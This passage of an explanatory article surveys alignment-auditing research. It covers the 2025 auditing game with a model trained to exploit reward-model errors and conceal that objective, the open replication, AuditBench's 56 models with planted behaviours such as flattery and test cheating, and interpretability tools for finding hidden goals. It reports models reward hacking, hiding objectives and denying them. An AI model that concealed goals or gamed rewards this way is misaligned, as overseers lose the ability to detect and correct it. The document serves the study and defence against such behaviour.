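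Side effects are another difficulty. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods on 15 measures, and none achieved more of the intended change than the study's baseline without causing more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended change and the side effects.

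Turner and Mark Kurzeja found a related limit when they tried steering vectors on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. The vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, by more than 10% and mostly preserved the models' other abilities. But with an updated version of Gemini, the vectors could not beat simply giving the model better instructions, and Turner and Kurzeja ended the project.

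## The blind test of whether auditors can find a hidden objective

Nobody chose the mouse's goals, so Mini and colleagues had no known answer to check their conclusions against. The 2025 study by Marks, Meek and many others avoided this problem because the researchers had planted the objective themselves.

An *alignment audit* investigates whether a model has undesired objectives or behaviours. In an *auditing game*, one team plants a known problem in a model and others try to find it. The details of this game given here come from a news report and from later studies that used the same model or a copy of it, not from the 2025 paper itself.

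### The planted objective

Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, a second model that has learned to predict how people would rate an answer. The reward model scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models make mistakes, and if one scores flattery too highly, the language model may learn to flatter.

The planted objective was to do whatever reward models supposedly rate highly, even where the ratings are wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe the model, a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Its training text included synthetic documents about a made-up University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 errors that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as rating recipes higher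 when they include chocolate, but others could hurt people, such as rating answers lower when they tell the user to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the errors and to avoid revealing its objective.

The researchers held back the other five errors to test whether the model had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models or just 47 separate habits. Only a general objective would give it a particular reason to exploit errors that it had read about but never practised exploiting. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) lists as one of the model's strengths as a test case that some of its bad behaviour came purely from generalisation.

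The model had read about all 52 errors, so the reading alone may have taught it to exploit them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. After the model had read the documents, they trained it to prefer answers that exploited more of the errors, leaving out every example that involved the five held-back ones. The model still became more likely to exploit those five, which the documents alone can't explain. When they instead trained it to imitate high-scoring answers, the objective generalised less well, so a model can apparently learn the habits without learning much of the objective.

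### Four teams

According to VentureBeat, four teams of researchers investigated the original model. Three had its weights (its parameters) and samples of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed to find the objective despite extensive efforts.

One useful trick was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to hide its objective when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the user. Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans".

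Researchers also used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can try to work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. In this model, some features connected with the hidden objective were active even when the question was innocuous.

The outcome suggests that access matters a great deal, but it can't show which kind. The three winning teams had both the weights and the data, so either might have been enough. Three teams is also a small sample. If teams with this much access succeeded only half the time, all three would still win one time in eight.

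### What a known answer makes it possible to measure

In an ordinary audit, researchers can check whether the problems they found are real, but they can't tell how many they missed. Planting a problem lets them measure that too. This matters if a developer wants to cite an audit as evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Marks suggested to VentureBeat that a company could give a new model to people with a record of finding hidden goals, and that if they found none, this would be some assurance.

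How much assurance depends on how often those people succeed when there is something to find. Suppose that p is the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden goal, and c is the probability that the auditors would catch it. If they never report a goal that isn't there, then after an audit that finds nothing

P(hidden goal) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

If the probability p of a hidden goal is 10% before an audit, it falls to 2.7% when auditors who catch 75% of hidden goals find nothing. When auditors who catch 13% find nothing, it falls only to 8.8%, so their result is hardly reassuring.

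The assumption about false alarms also needs testing, but a game whose only model has a hidden objective can't test it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test that included harmless models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, which made them easier to catch.

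The rate at which auditors catch planted problems is only useful if real problems are similar. Marks acknowledges that this model is artificial in several ways. Its unusual training made it less coherent in ways unrelated to its objective, and its output sometimes showed confusion about what a reward model is. The synthetic documents also more or less state the hidden objective, so an auditor who finds one understands most of it. A model that picked up a bad objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

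In a comment on Marks's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that simple questioning is very effective in these tests because current models are bad at keeping secrets. Greenblatt doesn't expect it to work on the systems that would be most dangerous.

### AI investigators

Human auditors can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also vary in skill, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. In July 2025 Anthropic therefore had an AI agent play. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internals. It found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was sticking to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

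These figures may overstate the agent's performance, because Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent. Anthropic took measures against overfitting, but no second game of similar quality existed for checking the result.

Marks then proposed judging auditing tools in general by whether they raise an agent's success rate on a standard set of games. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed, arguing that major scientific advances bring new concepts that nobody can score in advance, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. Marks agreed that a bad metric is worse than none, but thought this one could become good and asked for objections to the metric itself.

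Fabien Roger expected most tools to work either almost always or almost never on a given model, so an improvement from 50% to 60% would matter little. On this view, most of the value comes from building good test models, which takes a lot of work. Marks estimated that the 2025 model had taken eight to twelve months of full-time work, although another of similar quality might now take one and a half to three.

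### Questioning the rebuilt model

The replication made such a model available to everyone, but questioning it revealed less than questioning the original. In the 2025 study, having the model write the user's next message revealed information about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found that both methods almost always failed on their finished model. They had changed the base model and parts of the training, so it is hard to say which change caused the failures. But the result does show that whether a questioning method works can depend on details of how a model learned to hide its objective.

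Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, had more success with the same copy. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of other models, then trained a single add-on that made those models describe their own behaviours. Across 100 questions, the rebuilt model described 16 of its 52 behaviours with the add-on and two without it, but it never reported trying to score well with reward models. An auditor using the add-on would have learned a good deal about the model's behaviours but would still have had to work out the objective behind them.

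Asking the model directly is even less reliable. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked yes-or-no questions of a Llama model with this kind of planted objective. It answered yes when asked if it had a hidden objective, but so did the unmodified Llama, so the answer did not distinguish the two. The model with the planted objective also claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had given it.

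Cooney and colleagues also question whether models like this are lying at all. A model may have learned to deny something by reflex, without believing anything that contradicts the denial. A lie detector might then fail on it because there is no lie to detect. There is some evidence that the rebuilt model did have such a belief, since it could explain its odd habits as the result of reward-model errors before it learned to conceal them. That doesn't settle what it believed afterwards.

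### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with example conversations showing it, and used two kinds of training to discourage the models from confessing.

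An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and won if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it won 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box ones, but they needed help from a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers to the agent:

| Black-box tool | Agent writes the prompts | Second model writes the prompts |
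|---|---|---|
| Continuing a piece of raw text | about 35% | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | about 35% | 53.2% |
| Continuing from a given opening to the answer | about 35% | 51.6% |

The agent often failed to use a tool on its own initiative. In two thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool, the agent never used it.

How a model had acquired its behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent won 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It won 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The raw-text tool won more than 80% of the time on the models trained on documents, probably because continuing raw text closely resembles how they had learned. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation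 by more than 2.1 percentage points. Roger had predicted roughly this pattern.

It also raises some doubt about whether the 2025 game's results would carry over to harder cases, because the model in that game had learned about reward models from documents too.

The benchmark can make small advances look larger than they are. Shenoy and colleagues reported that their add-on won 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. *AuditBench* now lists the raw-text tool at 58.0%, which leaves a lead of about one percentage point.

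### Why sparse autoencoders helped in some tests but not others

The evidence on sparse autoencoders seems contradictory at first. They helped in the 2025 game, but in *AuditBench* they gave the agent little benefit on any group of models. Much of the disagreement goes away once one looks at the text on which researchers trained the autoencoder itself:

| Test | Planted documents in the autoencoder's training text? | Result |
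|---|---|---|
| 2025 game, human teams | Yes | Features pointed to the hidden objective |
| July 2025, AI investigator | Yes | The agent could win |
| July 2025, AI investigator | No | The agent failed |
| December 2025 replication | No | One relevant feature, but no blind test |
| AuditBench | No | Little benefit overall |
| May 2026, AI investigator | No | No reliable benefit |

A sparse autoencoder learns features for things that come up often in its training text. If that text includes many documents about reward-model errors, the autoencoder can learn a feature for those errors, which the auditor can then use to find the documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the tool may then be little more than a complicated way of searching for incriminating data. When they trained a sparse autoencoder on general text instead, it had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate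 in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

This would also explain an exception in *AuditBench*, where one of the behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In one group of models, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs by conversation and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. Regulation is a common topic in ordinary text, so a general-purpose autoencoder is likely to have features for it.

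The replication fits less well. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used an autoencoder that had not been trained on the planted documents, and still found a feature that became active when the model exploited quite different errors, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. But they already knew the hidden objective when they picked this feature out of the 20 most active ones. In the original Llama, it responds mostly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so an auditor who didn't know the objective could easily have passed over it. The researchers are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

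The auditor's skill probably matters too. In *AuditBench*, the autoencoder sometimes gave the agent a good clue, such as features about the format of programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a human expert might have done better with the same clue.

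### Reading the objective without the training data

In a real audit, nobody knows which documents to include, and there may be none that state the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore replayed the 2025 game with a new tool, the *natural language autoencoder*. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

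According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor using these autoencoders without access to the training data found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time. With other tools, and still without the training data, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to show one of its habits, and the autoencoder's descriptions then labelled the habit as a known reward-model error.

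This is the best evidence so far that an auditor can find the objective in the model's activations without first finding it in the data. But the descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and the auditor still failed in most runs. The models that write and read the descriptions also started as copies of the model under investigation, so they had absorbed the planted documents even though their later training text left those documents out. An auditor of a real model could also start from copies of it, so this is fair, but the tool may work less well on an objective that no document described.

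Auditors that could search only the early training text, which contained the planted documents, often found them almost immediately. Auditors that could search all the training data did worse because they tended to assume the problem came from the later stages and looked there.

A newer method needs neither the training data nor an interpretation of the model's activations. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of its adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it everywhere more easily than one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven models with AuditBench behaviours from the unmodified model they came from, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adjustable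 numbers could change. Turner, who supervised the maze project, is a co-author.

The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, and the training examples only have to be on a related topic. But somebody still has to suspect the behaviour first, and the AuditBench agent often failed to guess the right one. Kane and colleagues chose these seven partly because the models showed their behaviours clearly, and they haven't yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.
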